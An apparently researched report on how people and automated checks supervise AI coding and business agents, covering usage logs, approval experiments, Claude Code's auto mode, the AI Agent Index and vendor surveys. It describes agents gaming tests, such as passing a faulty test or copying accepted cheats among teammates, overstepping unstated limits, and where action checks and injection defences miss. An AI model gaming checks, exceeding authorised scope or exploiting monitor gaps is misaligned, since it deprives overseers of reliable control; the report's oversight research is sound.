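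Other findings fit this interpretation. In the June study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it, much as a manager does with a competent employee. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions need not mean worse results. Baumann and colleagues also found that developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they shared the work with it.

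But the same figures could come from people who are paying less attention. Once users turn approvals off, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent during a turn, so they could interrupt more often even while watching less closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. And many interruptions have little to do with oversight. If 32% of experienced users' interruptions supply context or corrections, as in the overall sample, these users interrupt for that purpose in only about 3% of turns.

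The Stanford data also show that developers can object often and still miss security weaknesses. Those who relied most on the agent objected as often as the others but let more weaknesses through. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers finally accepted. It found 0.47 newly introduced weaknesses per 1,000 lines where agents had written virtually all the code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 where people wrote everything. Differences between projects may explain some of the gap.

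To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether people step in at the right moments. For example, 50 of 1,000 turns might contain a serious mistake, and users might interrupt 90 of the 1,000. If their interruptions were unrelated to the mistakes, they would stop about four or five of the 50 bad turns. If they were supervising well, they would stop most of the 50 before the damage was done.

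To measure how well users catch agents' mistakes, independent reviewers would have to examine a random sample of finished sessions, including those in which nobody complained, list the mistakes, and check which ones the user caught and how quickly. Following the same users over time on comparable tasks would show whether individuals change their habits or heavy users were different to begin with. None of these usage studies reviewed sessions this way or followed the same users on comparable tasks.

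### Supervision in a biology laboratory

An observer can ask supervisors what they understood, which logs do not record. Passi and Singh spent time with a team of biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory. The team tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks using methods that scientists would accept. It gives an agent a task, lets it run and then studies the output and the logs. Conditions for supervision were good because the team had expert knowledge, reference answers and time to investigate, but all three practices that Passi and Singh describe still had weaknesses.

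The team's audits after a run show that an agent can reach a correct answer by a faulty method. One agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. Instead, it presented one fly's measurement as the group average, and it passed the test only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed the agent's steps.

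The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, relied on graphs of the intermediate results to monitor a different task. The agent had to label whether a leg was on the ground or swinging at each moment of a fly's walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the line for one leg should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step in the analysis went wrong.

This is a quick and sensible check, but it can miss a small error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error, and the graph still looks plausible. Ryo was checking the agent's work rather than watching it continuously, so the case shows what a person monitoring an agent needs to see, but not whether anyone could react in time.

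The project team disagreed about how much to tell the agent before it started. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the longer version could "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent was slightly more accurate with the maximal prompt, but that prompt also cost more to run, which Ryo had not expected. Success with the maximal prompt was also weaker evidence of how the agent would perform for a scientist who wrote a shorter one.

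The fruit fly case shows how a usage log can miss a failure. A user who checked only the final figures would have accepted them, and the log would have recorded a completed task with no refusals, interruptions or complaints. Because the case comes from one laboratory, it cannot show how common such failures are.

### Harm that nobody noticed

All the usage studies are limited to what was recorded. Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so their 0.07% leaves out damage that went unseen and mistakes that developers fixed without comment. Anthropic can record that a user approved a command, but not whether the user read it.

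Most of the evidence also comes from coding. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool requests in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Code is unusually easy to supervise because a developer can run it, compare versions and undo changes before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, so programmers' habits may be a poor guide to how people supervise agents in those fields.

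Much of the data comes from companies that sell the agents. Anthropic supplied most of the figures on approvals and has a commercial interest in how people interpret them. In its February study, it argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action, saying they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The Stanford data provide some independent evidence, but they come from early adopters who chose to publish their logs and may be more careful than most users.

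Unattended agents are also largely missing from the evidence. Anthropic's June study excluded non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. In those runs, an agent may work from a script or schedule with nobody at the screen, so there are no interruptions to count.

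## Experiments on human approval and automated checks

Researchers can plant mistakes in an experiment and see which ones people miss, which usage logs rarely show. There are few controlled studies of people supervising agents, and most are small. They generally find that people miss many errors, which is one reason AI companies now leave most approvals to an automated action check. These checks also have weaknesses, especially when nobody has stated the limits of a task or when many agents work together.

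### How many errors people catch

Some experiments tested how people approve or refuse an agent's actions. For the largest, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to approve or refuse an agent's commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about actions that broke the user's stated restrictions.

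Other experiments tested whether people notice problems in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers used a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a fault that the available tests did not detect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, so that a recruiting agent, for example, favoured the wrong candidate.

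| Study | Supervisors | Errors caught or noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% of dangerous commands |
| Li and colleagues | 303 people, mostly frequent AI users | 8.6% to 25% noticed a problem, depending on the warning |
| Yan | 113 people outside software | 40% to 60% of unrequested actions, depending on the approval system |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 45% to 76% of forbidden actions, depending on the prompt |
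| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 39% of hidden faults |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 technology company employees | 54% of wrong answers |

The results vary partly because the tasks do. Volunteers who see a forbidden action half the time soon learn to expect one, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to ordinary use. But the testers were not protecting their own code and had little to lose, so developers working on their own systems might do better. In Yan's study, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help.

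### What helps people notice

Repeated prompts made people less careful. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulation had assumed this kind of fatigue, and Anthropic observed it in real people.

People approved fewer forbidden actions when they were shown more information. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies full invoice records into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step. Across the scenarios, participants approved 55% of forbidden actions when the prompt gave a short description of each action. This fell to 33% when the prompt also showed the exact action, the user's original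 restriction and a log of earlier steps, and to 24% when it organised the same facts around the consequence of approving. The drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance.

The better prompts also doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and raised refusals of legitimate requests from 8% to 14%. If only five requests in 1,000 were harmful, a 14% refusal rate would mean refusing about 140 legitimate ones.

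Interrupting people helped too. Among Li and colleagues' participants, 8.6% noticed a problem when they had seen one general notice at the start, 20% when a reminder appeared beside every answer, and 25% when an alert stopped their work because the output looked suspicious. Most people still missed the problem even with the alert, which only works if software can detect the problem.

In the programming study, participants readily found faults that made the tests fail, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden ones. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task without faults came in between. The groups are small, but the result suggests that seeing a failure makes people more alert only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with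 AI agents made no difference. This supports the worry that supervisors who lose the skill to do the work will become worse at checking it.

People may notice more errors if they take part in the work. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a study with 16 participants in which people who could inspect and change each step of a spreadsheet task found errors that a review of the finished sheet would have missed.

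Writing rules in advance did not help in Yan's study. One group approved or refused each of the assistant's 18 actions and blocked 60% of the seven that were unrequested. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and users blocked 54% of them. A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked 40%. Given a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules.

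People who miss an error seldom realise it. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a hidden fault in place. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster, but the results imply that they caught the same number of wrong answers with it as without it, 13 of 24. When people accepted a wrong answer, the new display raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control under all three systems. Users' reports that they feel in control are therefore weak evidence that they are in control.

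### How an automated action check works

Auto mode, the automated action check in Claude Code, reviews only some of the agent's actions. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. Users can exempt narrow kinds of command too, such as running a code formatter. A separate model reviews most other actions, including typed commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

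According to Anthropic, this checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the checking model into an approval. The tool results are withheld because they may contain prompt injections, which are hostile instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. A separate program scans incoming material for such text and warns the agent about it. But the checking model may lack facts it needs. For example, if an agent looks up a job by name and cancels it, the checking model cannot tell from the job's number alone whether the job belonged to the user.

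The check has two stages. A quick yes-or-no decision leans towards blocking, and a slower review then reconsiders any action it flags. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and bypassing review. The checking model must also judge whether the user authorised the action. For example, if a user says "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code) and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the check should block it. The user may have meant only the copies on one computer, and the deletion may be permanent.

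When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the check. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run instead.

### Misses and false alarms

Anthropic ran auto mode's check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143 (14%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked only 943. As Willison points out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

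The miss rate depends heavily on the actions tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the check. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test that used ordinary maintenance tasks in which the user's request left some limits unstated.

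| Actions used to test auto mode | Misses per 1,000 such actions |
|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 57 |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 70 |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 110 |
| Real cases in which an agent overstepped at Anthropic | 170 |
| Actions beyond limits that the user had not stated | 540 |

The two highest rates come from small samples, of 52 and 24 actions. When Yang and colleagues reran the check on the same 24 actions, misses varied between 10 and 16. They also chose tasks designed to be ambiguous, so 540 is not an estimate for everyday use. Other companies' checks did worse on these tasks. OpenAI's check for Codex missed 93% of the out-of-scope actions its agent proposed, and the check in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%.

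Most of these misses occurred because nothing the user or the tools had supplied ruled out the proposed action. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and project the agent could touch. The Claude Code check's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and the other two checks also improved greatly. When the agents repeated the tasks with these limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Using stronger models for the checks did not reliably help.

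The rate of false alarms also varied. Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, while the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. The slower stage removed most of these false alarms but raised the miss rate on the real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%. In the tests with unstated limits, Claude Code's check blocked 37% of the permitted actions. Stating the limits reduced both false alarms and misses.

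When dangerous actions are rare, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can block far more harmless actions than dangerous ones. If agents took ten million actions and 1,000 were dangerous, a check with an 11% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would block 890 dangerous actions and about 40,000 harmless ones. Only about one block in 46 would be justified.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. It made ten attempts at each of 72 attacks that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no check, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with the Codex check and 19.03% without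 it, which suggests that the check stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser tools. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such check can stop every attack that arrives through third-party software.

Evidence from real use points the same way. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and a model, rather than a person, graded the harm.

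### Automated checks become the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user had already chosen another setting. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, extending the check well beyond programming. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan.

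The code editor Cursor also has an automated action check, which is on by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's checking model can open project files before it decides, because whether it is safe to run a program depends on what the program contains. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked. The check therefore rarely gets in the way, but Gomes and McPeak do not report how many dangerous actions it misses.

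### Who is in control when a model does the checking

Automated checks move the user from approving actions towards observing them. Whether people still have effective control depends partly on who sets the limits.

Anthropic writes the default rules for auto mode and the fixed instructions for applying them. Users can change which systems count as trusted, what the check blocks and which exceptions it makes, and company administrators can set a default mode or turn auto mode off. Many people will probably keep the defaults. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a sentence about the limits of each task would help more than a better checking model, but they took these sentences from the answer key. Nobody has shown that ordinary users would write such sentences, and Yan's participants mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask".

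An automated check may also approve actions that the user has explicitly forbidden. With the limits in place, the Codex check rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised, but it still approved 16 of them, all of which it had rated as medium risk. Yang and colleagues found that it usually justified these approvals on the grounds that the action was small or could be undone.

When a check blocks an action, it notifies the agent first, and both Anthropic and Cursor designed their checks so that the agent can often find another route without involving the user. This avoids interruptions, but users may learn less about what their agents attempt. Users also get no warning when a check mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one.

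Users can interrupt the agent or switch back to manual approval at any time, but automated checks strengthen the limits on an agent more than they help people notice its mistakes. This is probably a good trade-off for most commands, since Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous ones. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

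### Cheating that spreads among agents

An automated action check usually evaluates one agent's next action, but agents increasingly read and build on each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on groups of such agents, with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct answer failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

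Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' submissions. When the record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, 33% of agents cheated even in the first round, when the record was still empty, because they had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

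Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer examine the submissions, and it approved only one cheat in 172. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents that saw them also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, and even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass the test.

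Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not mark the cheat as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents copied it. That number fell to 12 after one warning about the faulty test and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. In the 256-agent networks, however, every agent followed the rules on the second problem.

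The results may not hold for every model. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the study cannot show how often cheating begins or spreads among deployed agents.

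Even so, the experiments show a weakness in judging a check by its miss rate alone. The estimate of 110 misses per 1,000 dangerous actions is based on a fixed number of attempts, but a miss that other agents can see may lead to more attempts. In a hypothetical team of 100 agents with a check that stops 89% of cheats, suppose one accepted cheat became visible to the other 99. If 94% of them copied it, there would be 93 new attempts, and about ten would get through.

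Some checks already cover more than one agent. Anthropic's auto mode reviews the task when one agent delegates work to another, and reviews the second agent's actions when it reports back. This may catch a bad instruction or a compromised second agent, but agents can also pick up a bad example from code in a shared folder. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. It is not yet known whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading.

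## What developers disclose and what companies report

Outsiders can judge a safeguard such as auto mode only if its developer publishes how it works and how often it fails. Anthropic has published both, but most companies that sell agents disclose much less. The AI Agent Index records what developers disclose about 30 prominent products. It has little on how customers use them, so evidence of use comes mainly from surveys, and many of the organizations that run these surveys sell tools for controlling agents.

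### How researchers compiled the AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compiled *The 2025 AI Agent Index* from 95 candidate agents found by AI research tools. They kept an agent only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely specified tasks. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for example through 10,000 web searches or a valuation of at least $1 billion. Finally, the agent had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills.

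These conditions exclude specialised agents and agents that companies use only in-house. GitHub Copilot is excluded because it only writes code, while Claude Code is included because people can also use it for other work.

Seven of the researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, including its price, approval requirements, off-switches and safety tests. That made 1,350 entries, and a second person reviewed each one. The researchers used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and opened accounts to look at the products where they could, but they did not test how any agent behaved.

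Developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. Developers who didn't respond may have found no errors or may not have checked, so the consultation is weak evidence that the entries are correct.

The 2025 edition of the Index, published in February 2026, still appears to be the latest. It describes products as they were on 31 December 2025, and some of it is already out of date. For example, it describes command-line agents as asking for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, but Claude Code now leaves most of those decisions to auto mode by default.

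### Autonomy, stopping and monitoring

The three types of product differ in how much they involve the user and how much their developers disclose about safety. The table's last column covers eight safety entries per agent, such as guardrails, test results and outside testing.

| Type of agent | Autonomy level | How users can take part | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
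| Chat (12) | 1 to 3 | In products such as Claude and ChatGPT, the agent completes a set of actions and waits for the next request | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser (5) | 4 to 5 | Some agents ask before logins or payments, but users often have little chance to step in during a task | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business (13) | 1 to 2 in design, 3 to 5 in use | Customers set the rules in advance, and an event such as a new email can then start the agent with nobody involved | 69 of 104 (66%) |

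The level can also change within one product. Ordinary chat is level 1, but a "deep research" request in the same window can run at levels 3 to 5, so users may not realise that a request will set off actions with real consequences. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents for sales and customer service. These agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

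Developers document a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four others that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop might have to shut down the agents that take orders in order to stop a faulty refund agent, which gives staff a reason to hesitate before stopping it.

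Monitoring options vary too. Ten agents show a detailed record of their actions, and six show only a summary of their reasoning. Five offer a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. For many of the business agents, public documents do not make clear whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

### Safety evaluations and outside testing

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the thirteen agents that operate at the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count depends on what qualifies, because a case study in the same paper lists dedicated safety reports for only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product.

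Many other developers rely on tests of the underlying model. Those tests leave out the agent's tools, memory and permissions, so a model that passes them may behave differently once it has access to a company's payment account. It is also hard to say who is responsible for the missing tests. In Breeze, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot the platform, and the customer chooses the settings, so none of them sees the whole system.

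Developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 agents, and they list documented outside testing only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into its system but gives neither the method nor the results.

Developers were more willing to publish results that help sell a product. They reported capability benchmark scores for nine agents, often without matching safety results. Disclosure also varied greatly between companies. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, while those from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

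### "Not disclosed" and "does not exist"

The Index uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something does not exist. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 are blank in the "None found" sense. A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or shown them only to large customers, so the blank entries do not prove that 25 of the 30 agents had no safety testing.

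The Index can also overstate control, because it counts a documented stop button even if a user could not press it in time, as in the online shop example.

Even if a developer has tested an agent, customers cannot use unpublished results to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. A regulator without the power to demand those results has no more information than the customers. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to make reporting mandatory.

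Some press coverage, such as Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online*, went well beyond these findings. The researchers did not watch agents at work online, count how many were in use or measure how often they failed. Gizmodo also reported that 21 of the agents do not disclose that they are AI, and that most agent activity therefore passes for human traffic. The researchers had found no documentation of whether those 21 agents disclose this by default, and they did not measure traffic.

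The Index supports the narrower claim that some developers make their agents hard for websites to recognise. Six of the agents identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would, and Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past systems designed to block bots. This is a problem for website owners, but it differs from loss of control, because an agent can evade a website's defences while doing exactly what its user wants.

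### What builders of agents report

The people who build agents describe fairly tight control over them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, analysed the 86 responses about systems in live use or pilot projects, and interviewed 20 teams. Most of the researchers came from universities, with some from IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

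Of the 60 people who answered a question about run length, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check whether the agent's output was correct.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered in the interviews, developers limited the agent by setting its sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, then the risks. Another investigates software faults and writes reports, but engineers make any changes to the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated test environment with strict checks on the code it produced.

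These findings are reassuring, but they do not show that people check most of what deployed agents do. An average request to Claude Code leads to about ten actions, so ten steps can be a substantial piece of work, and a single step can delete a database. The 74% includes checks during development, so it does not measure how much live output people review.

The sample is also small and far from random. Pan and colleagues recruited people through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks. Companies with poor controls may have been less willing to take part. The team warns against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents. The team's funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which sell AI products and benefit if customers believe agents are under control.

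How long the limits last will depend partly on the reasons for them. When asked about their main development challenge, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance, which includes reliability, and only 3% chose governance. If teams keep runs short mainly because agents make mistakes, they may allow longer runs as models improve. Pan and colleagues think frequent human involvement could instead last as a deliberate design choice. Their data, from April to November 2025, cannot show which will happen.

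A survey by Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, also suggests that unsupervised agents were uncommon in 2025. In May and June, Gartner surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying "fully autonomous" agents, which it defined as needing no human oversight. The share with such agents in use may have been smaller, since the 15% includes managers who were only considering them.

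### Gravitee's millions of agents

Companies that sell security and management software for agents usually report much less control. Gravitee (2026), which sells an agent management platform, announced that large firms in the US and UK were using 3 million agents and described 1.5 million of them as "at risk of going rogue".

Nobody counted 3 million agents. The polling company Opinion Matters questioned 750 senior technology staff in December 2025, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK, according to IT Brief UK. As CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) explains, their firms had an average of 36.9 agents each. Gravitee multiplied this average by the estimated number of firms with at least 250 employees, 77,000 in the US and 8,250 in the UK:

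36.9 × 85,250 ≈ 3.1 million

This assumes that the surveyed firms are typical of all large firms. If firms with many agents were more likely to take part, the total is too high. A few large answers can also pull an average up. If 95 firms had ten agents each and five had 1,500, the average would be 84.5, although nearly every firm had only ten.

Gravitee announced that 47% of agents were not actively monitored and secured, while CSO Online reported 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so one of them may be the share that firms do monitor. Neither figure directly supports the claim about agents going rogue, because the respondents were describing their monitoring, and an unmonitored agent with narrow permissions may pose little danger.

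By June 2026, Gravitee's total had reached 7.2 million. CIO Influence's *New data shows 7+ million AI agents already at large* carried the company's announcement of both the figure and a new product to manage agents. The survey again covered 750 technology executives. The British total in Mitchell's (2026) *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130* also seems to be an average scaled up to all large firms, since 713,130 is exactly 8,250 × 86.44. Agent use may well have more than doubled in six months, but a different mix of respondents could also explain part of the rise.

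### JumpCloud's fall in human review

JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?* covers supervision more directly. JumpCloud sells software that controls which people and agents can access a company's systems. In its 2026 survey of 800 IT leaders in the US and UK, 26% said their organisations gave agents full autonomy for high-risk actions, with no human review, up from 11% six months earlier. Over the same period, the share requiring human review before such actions fell from 40% to 25%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was an automated review after the action.

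Chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 15 percentage points in samples of this size, but changes to the survey might. JumpCloud calls the trend only "directional" because it changed the wording of the questions, the possible answers and the mix of respondents. If the newer survey offered more ways to describe automated review, for example, some people would have chosen a different answer even if nothing had changed at their company.

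Everyone in the newer survey worked at an organisation that mainly used Google Workspace, Google's office software. The earlier figures appear to come from a September 2025 survey of 825 IT leaders, which the research firm Redpoint conducted for JumpCloud's *The Dual Disconnect* (2026). Both surveys covered organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees, so they provide little evidence about very large or very small ones.

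JumpCloud's press release *New Study* (2026) claimed in its headline that most organisations had "abandoned" human oversight of AI. The share that did not require human review before high-risk actions rose from 60% in the earlier survey to 75% in the newer one, so most organisations had no such requirement to abandon. The figures also leave out other forms of human oversight, such as limits on an agent's permissions.

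JumpCloud found that the organisations furthest along with AI were the most likely to allow high-risk actions without human review, and 35% did so, compared with 21% of the least advanced. JumpCloud suggests that these organisations have better safeguards, but its score for progress combines self-rated maturity, how widely an organisation uses agents and how unified its IT tools are. None of these directly measures whether anyone would notice or stop a harmful action.

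About half of the respondents were confident that they could manage AI securely, yet their organisations had adopted an average of only 3.1 of ten practices JumpCloud recommends. The least common, at 21%, was governance of "non-human identities", the accounts that agents and other software use to log in. JumpCloud sells a product for this purpose, so its choice of practices is not neutral. Still, the gap between confidence and practice fits Yan's finding that people can feel in control of an agent while approving things they never asked for.

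### Why the answers differ

The main surveys differ in what they counted as well as in whom they asked.

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 60 builders of deployed agents | Systems that take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | University-led research with gifts from technology companies |
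| Gartner | 360 managers of business software | Managers considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no oversight | 15% | Research and advice |
| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 senior technology staff | Agents without active monitoring and security | 47% or 53% | Agent management |
| JumpCloud, 2026 | 800 IT leaders | Organisations that allow high-risk actions without human review | 26% | Access control for people and agents |

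Figures on human oversight can differ widely for the same facts, depending on whether they count agents, decisions or organisations. Suppose a company has ten agents. Nine of them draft replies to customers and make 100 decisions a day each, all of which staff approve. The tenth issues refunds and makes 300 decisions a day that nobody checks. People supervise 90% of the agents and 75% of the decisions, but the company still counts as one that allows high-risk actions without human review.

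This may help explain a result that seems to contradict JumpCloud's. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. Both findings could be true if people check many routine decisions while some companies let agents take a few dangerous actions alone.

Sources also define "agent" differently. The AI Agent Index includes a product only if it uses tools and changes something outside the conversation. Gravitee's publicity describes agents as "digital workers" that carry out complex tasks "without human interference", a definition that would exclude many of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied. A respondent who counts every automated script will report far more agents than one who counts only systems that plan their own work.

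According to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*, the security company Salt Security found that 17.5% of organisations could interrupt agents automatically. The finding is narrower than the headline, because the other 82.5% may include companies whose staff can stop an agent by hand.

In the same survey, 49.8% reported or suspected unauthorised operations by agents. Gravitee found that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" security or privacy incidents in the past year. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study supported by the data-security company Rubrik, put the share with a "disruptive" incident at 98%. Counting suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones raises the total, and none of these figures measures how serious the incidents were.

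What respondents can report also depends on their jobs. Builders know how their own agent works but may not know about others in the company, while executives have a wider view but may be guessing. Manish Jain of the research firm Info-Tech told CSO Online that many organisations do not know how many agents they have or what those agents can access. If Jain is right, executives' figures for how many agents they have and what share they monitor are unreliable.

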